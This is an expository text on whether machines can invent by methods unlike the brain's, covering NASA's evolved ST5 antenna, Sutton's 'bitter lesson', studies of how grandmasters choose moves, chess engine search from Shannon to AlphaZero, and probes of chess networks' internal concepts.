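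The team encoded each antenna as a list of instructions for building it out of wire, so that a program could change the design. The instruction "forward" adds a piece of wire of a given length and thickness, and "rotate" changes the direction of the next piece. In the first version, the instructions described one arm, and the program added three copies of it, each a quarter-turn from the last.

The program then varied the instructions at random, so that some wires became longer or bent in a new direction. One version worked with 200 designs at a time.

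To test the designs, a simulator calculated how well each would send and receive signals. Real wire never comes out exactly as planned, so the program tested each design several times with small random errors in the angles and thicknesses, and kept the worst result. For the antenna that flew, the score was

F = v × g × s

and lower was better. Here v rises when too much of the signal bounces back where the antenna joins its cable, g rises when the signal is too weak in some directions, and s rises when it is uneven, which matters because the satellites spin. To calculate g, the program added up a penalty for each direction. In most directions the target strength was 2 decibels and the minimum was 0. A strength of 1.5 missed the target by 0.5, so the penalty was 0.5. Below the minimum, every missing decibel counted three times, so at −1 the penalty was

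(2 − 0) + 3 × (0 − (−1)) = 5

Some directions also counted for more than others.

The program selected the designs with the best scores, varied them and tested the results, generation after generation. It never needed an explanation of why a particular shape worked.

While the first antenna was in final testing, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, where the satellites also had to send signals in directions that the first design did not cover. The team changed the program and had a new antenna in less than a month. It is a single piece of wire with several odd bends, which *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* calls a structure "that expert antenna designers would likely not produce". It launched on the satellites on 22 March 2006 and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space, according to Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) in *Computer-Automated Evolution of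 an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

A contractor had already designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. On a model of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas were 38% efficient, while two evolved antennas were 93% efficient. The evolved design took about three person-months and the contractor's about five. The comparison is not entirely fair because, as Lohn and colleagues explain, the contractor had aimed for a strong signal at low angles, which the mission managers wanted, and the managers accepted a design that missed some of the formal requirements. When the team entered the first evolved antenna in a competition for programs that rival people, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that it performed comparably to the contractor's design, but that only the evolved antenna met the mission's requirements. The evolved antenna was at least as good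 as a professional's, and it was new, useful and not obvious, so it was an invention.

### Whether selection is too slow, and who set the goal

Natural selection is extremely slow, but a program does not have to wait for animals to mature. SpaceNews reported that the program took about 10 hours to produce the first ST5 antenna design and examined millions of antennas in that time. The speed depends on how long each design takes to test. An antenna simulator is fast and accurate, but a new drug may need years of trials, and a program that had to wait for them would get through very few generations.

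A second objection is that people set the goal. But NASA also set the contractor's goal, and that doesn't mean the contractor's engineers invented nothing. The objection is stronger when applied to the rest of the team's work. When the orbit changed, the engineers realised that an antenna with four identical arms could not send a signal straight up, so they told the program to look for designs with one arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been difficult to make accurately. In Boden's terms, the engineers changed the rules and the program explored what the new rules allowed. People also supplied the physics in the simulator. So the antenna shows that an unbrainlike method can do the exploring, but people did some of the inventing. More recent programs do more of the work. In AlphaEvolve, for example, language models suggest the changes.

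### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues that methods that don't work like a brain usually do better in the long run. He thinks AI researchers have repeated the same pattern for 70 years. They build their own understanding of a task into a program, which helps at first, but then progress slows. Eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computation, which keeps getting cheaper. Sutton singles out search (generating possibilities and comparing them) and learning as such methods.

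His examples include chess and speech recognition. In a 1970s competition sponsored by an American defence research agency, statistical programs that did much more computation beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Later programs did better still with even less human knowledge, even more computation and very large collections of examples. Programs for recognising images once looked for edges and simple shapes that researchers had chosen, but neural networks that learn from examples have replaced them.

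If Sutton is right, engineers who want inventive machines should not spend their time copying how people think. But he does not quite claim that any method will do. He objects to building in what people have discovered, and he wants machines that "can discover like we can". Brains also learn, so his examples count against giving a machine ready-made human concepts, but not against copying how the brain learns.

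The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that the human contribution had only shifted to other parts of the work. Researchers no longer tell an image-recognition program what a dog looks like, but they design a network that recognises an object wherever it appears in the picture, and people label the millions of photographs that train it. Brooks also complained that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for their computing, compared with the brain's 20, and that networks needed huge numbers of examples where a person might need a handful.

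Brooks is right that people still do a lot of the work. But they can design a network and label photographs without copying a brain, so his point is a stronger objection to the claim that machines can work without human help than to the claim that they can use a different method. His complaint about cost is more relevant, because a method too expensive for anyone to use is no better than Block's table.

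Other critics think the lesson holds only in some conditions. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that more computation works better when the future resembles the data, but that simple methods with built-in knowledge work better when conditions change. This matters for invention because an inventor often has to predict how something will behave in conditions nobody has recorded. A program can get around this problem if it can run new tests. The antenna program did so by combining general search with a simulator, which was reliable because people had built the laws of electromagnetism into it.

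*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson but adds that a system can need little knowledge of a subject and still benefit from specializing in it. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, but the program still does better if it works only on proteins. If so, machines might match people in many separate fields before any single machine does so in all of them.

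Sutton chose his examples from history, and it is easy to find successes for a method after it has won. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) says that both sides have mostly relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations. Sutton also does not think the methods of the 2020s are good enough. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh says Sutton thinks language models are a dead end because they cannot learn on the job. In Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, a talk from the same year, Sutton called for systems that learn from their own interactions with the world instead of only from human data.

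### What the view predicts

If any method will do, machines that work differently from people, and from one another, should match human inventors in one field after another as computing gets cheaper and the methods improve. Copying some feature of the brain might still be a good way to save energy or data, but engineers should be able to manage without it. Machines and people with equally good results should also often differ in other ways, such as how many possibilities they consider and what mistakes they make.

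Nothing could refute the broadest form of this view, because a defender can always say that nobody has found the right method yet. A more useful version, because evidence could count against it, is that some practical method unlike the brain's will match people across a stated range of problems. Researchers could test this with unsolved problems from many fields, whose answers neither people nor machines could look up. They would give both the same resources and have experts judge the results blind. If machines of several different designs all failed on the same kind of problem, even with a thousand times more computing, and a machine modelled closely on the brain then solved it, that would be good evidence that the method matters.

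## How grandmasters and chess engines choose a move

Chess has long been a test of whether a machine can match people by a different method. Psychologists have studied how strong players think since the 1890s, and programmers can list the steps that their engines (chess-playing programs) carry out. Playing strength is easy to compare because players have Elo ratings. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011), a player rated 200 points above an opponent has about a 76% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points above has about a 92% chance. An average tournament player is rated about 1,500, and a player normally has to reach 2,500 at least once to become a grandmaster.

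Most chess moves are not inventions, but every new idea in chess begins as a move that somebody chose. The way a player chooses moves therefore affects which ideas that player can find.

### What grandmasters consider

In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot describes experiments that he ran between 1938 and 1943. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud until they had chosen a move. Five grandmasters and five experts, who were strong players but not masters, worked on the same position. These are the averages, where a half-move is one move by one side:

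| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Possible first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line examined, in half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| All moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |

The grandmasters looked hardly any further ahead than the experts. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, while none of the five experts did. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters were better at picking which moves to examine. From experience, they recognized almost at once what kind of position it was and where to look.

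De Groot's experts were good players themselves, so his comparison may have hidden some differences. Chassy and Gobet report that later studies with weaker players have consistently found that stronger players search more. In *Adaptive expert decision making* (2004), Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet used very complex positions, and their strongest players searched up to ten times as much as players in earlier studies. Good players seem to rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and to calculate when a position requires it. Russek (2025) similarly found that players think longer when more calculation would help. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), the former world champion Garry Kasparov recalls a game from 1999 in which he saw a winning position 15 moves ahead, but later analysis showed that he had overlooked a shorter win.

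However, De Groot's main conclusion, that recognition matters most, has survived. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated his experiment with 22 players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, but the results still supported his conclusion. De Groot's grandmasters mentioned about 35 moves, and even ten times as many would be only 350.

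### Memory for real and scrambled positions

In 1944 de Groot tested recognition more directly. He showed four players, including himself, a position for a few seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Over 14 positions, the former world champion Max Euwe and de Groot, a weak master, each earned 93% of the possible points. An expert earned 68% and a weaker club player 51%. In one case Euwe saw a position for five seconds, remembered all 22 pieces and mentioned the only winning move.

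In another position, someone had mistakenly put a black pawn where a bishop should have been. De Groot assumed that the bishop was elsewhere on the board. He remembered what the pieces could do better than where they all stood, so he tried to work out the bishop's square from that. It could not be beside the black king, because he remembered that Black could castle. It could not be on certain other squares, because from there it would have attacked a pawn that he remembered as attacked only once.

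Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at positions with about 25 pieces. When the positions came from real games, the three players correctly placed about 16, 8 and 4 pieces from memory. As a control, the researchers also showed them positions with the pieces scattered at random. The master then did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master's advantage came from knowing chess, not from a better memory in general.

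Chase and Simon explained this with *chunks*, which are familiar groups of pieces such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but if each item is a chunk of four or five pieces, they can remember 20 pieces or more. Chunks may also help a player choose a move, because a familiar pattern can bring to mind what usually works against it. Chassy and Gobet cite estimates that a top player knows between 10,000 and 300,000 chunks. From 76,562 recorded games, they estimate that masters have also memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

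The psychologist Herbert Simon later helped correct the result about random positions. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in all but one, Chase and Simon's own. But the effect is small. Players rated 400 points higher recall about one more piece from a random board, compared with about five more from a real one. The chunk theory predicts a small effect, because a random board sometimes contains a familiar pattern by chance.

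### How an engine looks ahead

In principle, a machine could play perfect chess by following every possible line to the end of the game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ such lines. A machine that checked a million of them every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore proposed looking only a few moves ahead and estimating how good each resulting position was. This estimate is the engine's *evaluation*.

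He gave a rough formula as an illustration:

f = 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5W + 0.1M

Each letter stands for White's total minus Black's. Q, R, B, N and P count queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, W counts pawns with various weaknesses, and M counts legal moves. (Shannon also gave the king a value of 200, so that losing it would outweigh everything else.) Suppose that White is a knight ahead and a pawn behind, has one more weak pawn than Black and has five more legal moves. Then

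f = 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2

White is ahead by about two pawns. The formula works only in quiet positions. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White seems to be nine points ahead, but the lead will disappear on the next move.

The engine chooses a move by the *minimax* rule, which scores each move as if both sides will do what is best for themselves. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black would answer each move with the reply that leads to the lowest score, so White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. White plays the move worth +1.

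The engine can often reach the same decision without looking at every position. Suppose it has checked all three replies to White's best move and calculated that the move is worth +1. It then tries the second move, and the first reply leads to −7. It can ignore the other two replies, because Black already has an answer that makes this move worse than +1. If the same thing happens with the last move, the engine has evaluated five positions instead of nine. Programmers call this *alpha-beta pruning*.

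The savings grow quickly with depth. If every position has 35 legal moves, looking four half-moves ahead without pruning leads to

35 × 35 × 35 × 35 = 1,500,625

final positions. With pruning, and with the best move always tried first, the engine needs only enough positions to prove two things. To show that the chosen move is worth at least its score, it considers one move at each of White's turns and all of Black's replies, which makes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 positions. To show that White can't do better, it considers all of White's moves and one good reply to each, which makes 35 × 1 × 35 × 1 = 1,225. The position reached by best play on both sides is in both groups, so the total is

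1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449

An engine can't achieve this in practice, because it would have to try the best moves first, and it can only find those by searching. If it happened to try the worst moves first, it would save nothing. Engines therefore start with moves that are likely to be good, such as captures. A poor order slows the search but doesn't change the decision, because alpha-beta only skips positions that could not have affected it. A grandmaster's selection is riskier, because the grandmaster will not play the best move if it never comes to mind.

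### The attempts to imitate masters

Shannon distinguished two ways to search. A "type A" program examines every move to a fixed depth. A "type B" program examines only promising moves but follows forcing lines, such as a series of checks, much further. His reason for type B, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*, was that a machine should not waste time on "totally pointless variations". Masters also consider only a few moves, so the next decades of computer chess tested whether a machine had to choose as people do.

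Early programmers mostly preferred selective search, partly because of de Groot's experiments, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon published one such program in 1958. It generated moves from goals a human player might have, such as keeping the king safe or controlling the centre, and accepted the first move it rated good enough. It examined very few positions and played badly. Simon and Newell nevertheless predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

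Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer and world chess champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963, also tried to put a master's thinking into a program, called Pioneer. It considered only moves that helped a piece reach a target or stopped an enemy piece from doing so. Pioneer reportedly solved a few composed endgame problems while examining only a couple of hundred positions, but it never played a full game in competition.

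If a selective program left out an important move, it could walk into a simple trap. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin, at Northwestern University, rewrote their successful selective program so that it examined every move. Faster computers and alpha-beta pruning made this practical, and exhaustive programs took over during the 1970s. Sutton later used chess as one of his main examples of general methods overtaking human knowledge.

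This history refutes the claim that strong chess requires selecting moves as humans do. It does not show that human selection is a bad method, since grandmasters play very well with it. Botvinnik could describe some of the principles he used, but if the chunk theory is right, he also relied on tens of thousands of patterns he could not have listed. The failed programs had copied only a small part of what masters know.

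### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, took the search much further. According to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001), the machine used 480 custom chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the longer searches of the match. In three minutes it could look at every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves.

Speed alone could not have achieved this. With 35 moves in each position, 12 half-moves lead to about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ final positions, which Deep Blue would need roughly 850 years to search. Perfect pruning would reduce the number to about 3.7 billion, which would take 29 seconds. Real pruning is less efficient, but it still makes the search short enough for a tournament game.

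Deep Blue's developers wrote its evaluation by hand. Its chips recognised more than 8,000 features of a position, such as trapped pieces and gaps in the king's defences, and the developers adjusted how much each one counted. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, Campbell and colleagues decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation. They also tested Deep Blue in games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and added features to address weaknesses he exposed. Deep Blue therefore applied a great deal of human knowledge to far more positions than any human could examine.

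Deep Blue also searched some lines further than others, especially those in which one side has few reasonable replies. Its team chose this design after an earlier machine, Deep Thought, lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had calculated much deeper than it had. Searching those lines further reduced the search depth everywhere else by about two half-moves. Deep Blue was therefore partly selective, but it added promising lines to a complete search, which Campbell and colleagues called "insurance" against simple errors.

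Even so, engines examine far more positions than grandmasters do. Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, while de Groot's grandmasters mentioned an average of 35 moves in nearly ten minutes. They must have noticed more than they mentioned, but Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's speed at only two positions a second.

### Engines that learn to judge positions

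According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), Turing proposed combining search with evaluation in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue still worked this way 45 years later. The first big change came from programs for Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess. In 2006, programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of checking all of them. Plaat recalls that deliberately leaving out moves seemed strange, but it worked much better in Go than minimax did. DeepMind later combined this kind of sampling with neural networks in AlphaGo, then built AlphaZero, which could also learn chess.

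AlphaZero began with the rules of chess and a neural network that knew nothing else about the game. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, which guides how much attention the move gets, and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the search has found after that move, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move. (The real program also multiplies the second part by a number that grows slowly.) Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 60 times, with Q = 0.10 and P = 0.6, and another move 5 times, with Q = 0.05 and P = 0.1. Their values are

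0.10 + 0.6 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.20

0.05 + 0.1 × 10 / 6 ≈ 0.22

The search tries the second move next, although its results so far are worse, because it has received so little attention.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without being given human games or the values of the pieces. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities were closer to how often the search had tried each move, and its predicted result was closer to the actual one. The improved network guided the search better, which produced better games to learn from.

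In 2018 David Silver and colleagues reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million or so. AlphaZero relied much more on judgement about which lines deserved attention, as grandmasters do. It did not do a thousand times less computing, however, because it had to run every position through a large network on special chips.

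The resemblance is limited. AlphaZero still examined more positions in a second than a grandmaster considers in a whole tournament game. It also trained on 44 million games, while someone who played ten games a day for 80 years would play only 292,000.

Stockfish's developers then borrowed the idea of learned judgement. In 2020 they added a small neural network to evaluate positions, using a design that Yu Nasu had invented for the Japanese game shogi. Moving a piece changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough for Stockfish to examine many millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. Stockfish became much stronger, and in 2023 the developers removed the handwritten evaluation. They trained many of its networks on positions from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine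 modelled on AlphaZero. Both kinds of engine now learn their evaluations, but Stockfish still uses alpha-beta pruning and searches far more positions.

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess program that plays without explicit search. They used the chess engine Stockfish to assess the moves in positions from 10 million human games, then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those assessments. During play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program picks the move with the highest estimate. The program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, where ratings tend to be higher than official ones. Its rating against other programs was several hundred points lower.

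So a machine can play very strong chess without generating and comparing future positions one by one. However, the network learned from assessments that Stockfish had produced by searching. Training stored the results of a great deal of search in a form the network could use quickly, much as a grandmaster learns openings from other people's analysis. The network may also work out some future moves internally, although nobody programmed it to.

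### Chess engines and language models in 2026

No person can compete with the best engines on equal terms. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that a $50 program could crush most grandmasters, and engines have improved a great deal since then. Magnus Carlsen's highest official rating was 2,882, a record for a human player, while Stockfish is rated above 3,600 on lists that compare engines with one another. The two scales are not exactly comparable, because engines rarely play people in serious games.

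General language models were much weaker when Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, held a chess tournament for them in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, well below that of an average tournament player. Language models have since improved so much at other kinds of reasoning that this result is a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 play. A model that can run other programs can use Stockfish to choose its moves, so a test of the model's own ability has to prevent this.

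The general-purpose model o3 played chess badly even though it was already very good at competition mathematics. A specialised engine can be unbeatable at chess and unable to do anything else. A machine's chess rating is therefore a poor guide to the range of things it can invent.

### Kasparov and Dennett on Deep Blue

Shannon expected that a good chess program would force people either to accept "mechanized thinking" or to narrow their idea of what thinking is. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov narrowed his idea, writing that the machine was intelligent only "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent".

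In 1997 Kasparov was less dismissive. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes him as writing after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". During the match, commentators argued over whether one mysterious move was weak or subtle, and the programmers eventually traced it to a bug. Even experts can find it hard to tell from a machine's moves how it chose them.

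Kasparov's comparison of Deep Blue to an alarm clock is fair in one way, because Deep Blue could do only one thing. But an alarm clock rings when its owner has set it to, whereas Deep Blue found moves that its makers could not have found themselves. Kasparov was objecting to how Deep Blue chose its moves, not to their quality.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in MIT Technology Review (2007) that Kasparov's brain, like Deep Blue, was "a massively parallel search engine", with excellent ways of ignoring unpromising lines. Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis for it, but Kasparov had likewise learned from books, coaches and other players. Since nobody knew how Kasparov's brain found its moves, Dennett said there was "not yet any evidence at all" that its methods were so different from Deep Blue's.

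Kasparov and Deep Blue chose moves through different steps and represented positions differently. Grandmasters consider dozens or hundreds of moves, while Deep Blue considered billions. Grandmasters also remember positions from real games far better than scrambled ones, whereas a computer stores both equally well.

Dennett's view is more convincing at a coarser level. He admitted that the two searches probably had very different shapes, but denied that this made them entirely different ways of choosing a move. In *What's Wrong With HAL?*, Ford and Hayes (1997) noted that people also look ahead and evaluate positions, and called the differences "more quantitative than qualitative". Some support for this comes from a simpler board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) predicted people's moves fairly well with a model that looks ahead,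 evaluates positions and drops poor options. Better players seemed to plan further ahead.

But Dennett also suggested that Kasparov's brain must do huge amounts of "brute force" computing, because the work has to get done somehow. Billions of neurons do work at once, but they could be recognising familiar patterns instead of generating billions of future positions. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained shows that a system can find strong moves without explicit search. Dennett was right, though, that calling Kasparov's ability "intuition" does not explain it.

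Kasparov regretted that programmers had given up trying to make a machine play chess by thinking like a person. He thought that approach would be more fruitful than running faster searches on faster computers. AlphaZero later showed that he was right to want new methods, but it learned from its own games, and its designers had not tried to copy how people think.

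## Where players of equal strength differ

A chess rating sums up a player's results in ordinary games. It does not show how the player would handle a strange position or the ideas behind the moves. Both matter for invention, because inventors often face problems unlike any they have met before. To study them, researchers have examined the numbers inside chess networks and looked for positions where very strong programs fail.

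### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only from its own games, so it could not have copied human ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless looked for such ideas in its network. For each position, every layer of the main network produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a simple formula that tries to tell from these numbers whether a concept applies, such as whether the opponent is threatening checkmate. It multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, 0 and 1, and the probe had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 and a constant of −0.4. Then

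0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.4

A positive total means "yes". McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested each probe on other positions. If a probe does much better than chance, the layer contains information about the concept in an easily readable form.

Many human concepts passed this test. Probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network considers the opponent's next move to some extent. The probes also predicted most of the variation in the scores that an older version of Stockfish gave to positions. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and piece mobility became important later.

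The probes' mistakes revealed that the two engines deal with exchanges in different parts of the program. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe favoured White too much, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore an unfinished exchange because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to account for the capture.

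### What a failed probe shows

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed the network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to play without explicit search. They tested for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (knights on advanced squares where pawns protect them). In early layers the best probes were right up to 85% of the time. In deep layers accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lomasov and colleagues concluded that the network uses human concepts in its early layers and increasingly "alien" ones as it selects a move.

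One less dramatic explanation is that the network might use the information and then discard it. McGrath and colleagues suggested this for AlphaZero, where they saw a similar fall for some concepts, including threats.

The information may also still be there in a form that the probe cannot read. Suppose that two units are each either on (1) or off (0), and that a concept applies when exactly one of them is on. The two units settle the matter completely, but no probe of the kind described above can read the answer. Call the weights a and b and the constant c. To say "yes" when only one unit is on, the probe needs

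a + c > 0 and b + c > 0

To output "no" when both units are off, the probe needs c to be zero or less. But then a + b + c is at least (a + c) + (b + c), which is positive, so the probe wrongly outputs "yes" when both units are on.

Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network that took a whole layer as input. It generally did worse than the simple probes, although it had more information. This suggests it had too few examples to learn from, since the main collection contained only 1,500 positions.

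A successful probe can also mislead. It may have detected something that only tends to accompany the concept, or something the network never uses. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its moves change.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off its search and used only the network that proposes moves. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though nothing happens on h4 until White's next turn.

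Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each square. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that spoiled the solution, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original board. They repeated this for each square and layer in about 22,500 puzzles. In one of the middle layers, replacing the activations for the square of the player's second move had a large effect, enough, on average, to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to about 13%. Most other squares mattered much less. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

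Leela solved these puzzles and a weaker network did not, so they do not show that Leela looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh half-move, and evidence that the network considers more than one line of play.

Leela's network can find a good move and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles it had the right move in a middle layer but ended up choosing a safer one. Sacrifices featured in 57% of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 26% of those it solved. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken its preference for safe play, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten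 puzzles.

Leela's network also estimates who will win, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it estimated better winning chances after the right move than after the move it chose. Comparing the two resulting positions would therefore have corrected most of these mistakes. This is one reason engines still search, even though their networks have learned to look ahead a little.

Leela's network looks ahead to future moves, as human players do, although its designers did not build this in. The resemblance is coarse, because a grandmaster goes through one line after another and can describe them, while the network processes its future moves together in a single pass through 15 layers.

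### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If an engine has useful ideas that people lack, people may be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compared the lines AlphaZero preferred during its search with lines it rejected. They looked for patterns of activations that were consistently stronger or consistently weaker along the preferred lines, and treated each as a possible concept.

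Most of these candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and checked whether it improved on other positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed any concept they could describe just as well with patterns from human games as with patterns from AlphaZero's games.

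Four grandmasters took part in the final test. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each was given puzzles based on three or four concepts but not told what the concepts were. They tried to solve the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

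| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the specific concepts. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero moves, so the players may have only learned to look for stranger moves than usual, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. In their comments on the later puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one, similar to what Leela's network does in its forgotten puzzles.

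In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero planned to give up a pawn in front of its own king to open lines of attack. A grandmaster called this "not natural". Human players learn general rules, such as keeping the king safe, that help them decide which moves to consider. No one taught AlphaZero these rules, and it seems to give less weight to the value of the pieces. It also has no reason to hurry, whereas people get tired and often prefer a simple win to a slow one. People may also choose a slightly worse move that is hard for a human opponent to answer.

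AlphaZero's plans were therefore partly new to some of the world's best players, although they combined familiar elements such as sacrifices and open lines. People seem to have been able to understand and use at least some of these plans once they had seen them.

### Shuffled starting positions

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are useless, but the rules are otherwise almost the same. Lomasov and colleagues collected 240 Chess960 positions and found that probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on them. They describe a fall of 10–20%, but their detailed results show falls of about 1 to 12 percentage points. They took this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. However, the positions were also unfamiliar to the probes, which may have failed even where the network did not.

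A network's performance in Chess960 is better evidence. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar but weaker network on ordinary chess alone. In Chess960, more than 99% of its moves were legal, although nothing restricted it to legal moves. On Lichess, its rating was 1,571 in Chess960 and 1,550 in ordinary chess. But in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960.

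Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start, while the people on Lichess also lose the benefit of their memorised openings. The network and its human opponents may therefore have got worse by similar amounts. This would fit Chase and Simon's finding that a master's memory for positions depends heavily on familiar patterns.

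The network did much worse at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. About 96% of its moves were still legal, but it came last in the tournament. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black, even though its training had never rewarded capturing every piece. So it could apply some of what it had learned to a new goal, but not very well.

### Positions that engines misjudge

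In 2017 the Penrose Institute, which promotes Roger Penrose's ideas about the mind, published a position meant to show that people understand something about chess that computers do not. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against White's four pawns. By the usual values of the pieces, Black is 29 points ahead. But Black's own pawns hem in the queen and rooks so that they cannot move, and all three bishops are on dark squares. White can keep the king on light squares, where the bishops can never attack it. After 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, White can claim a draw.

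A strong player can see this quickly. An engine that looks 20 or 30 moves ahead still calculates a huge advantage for Black at the end of every line, because the 50 moves have not yet passed.

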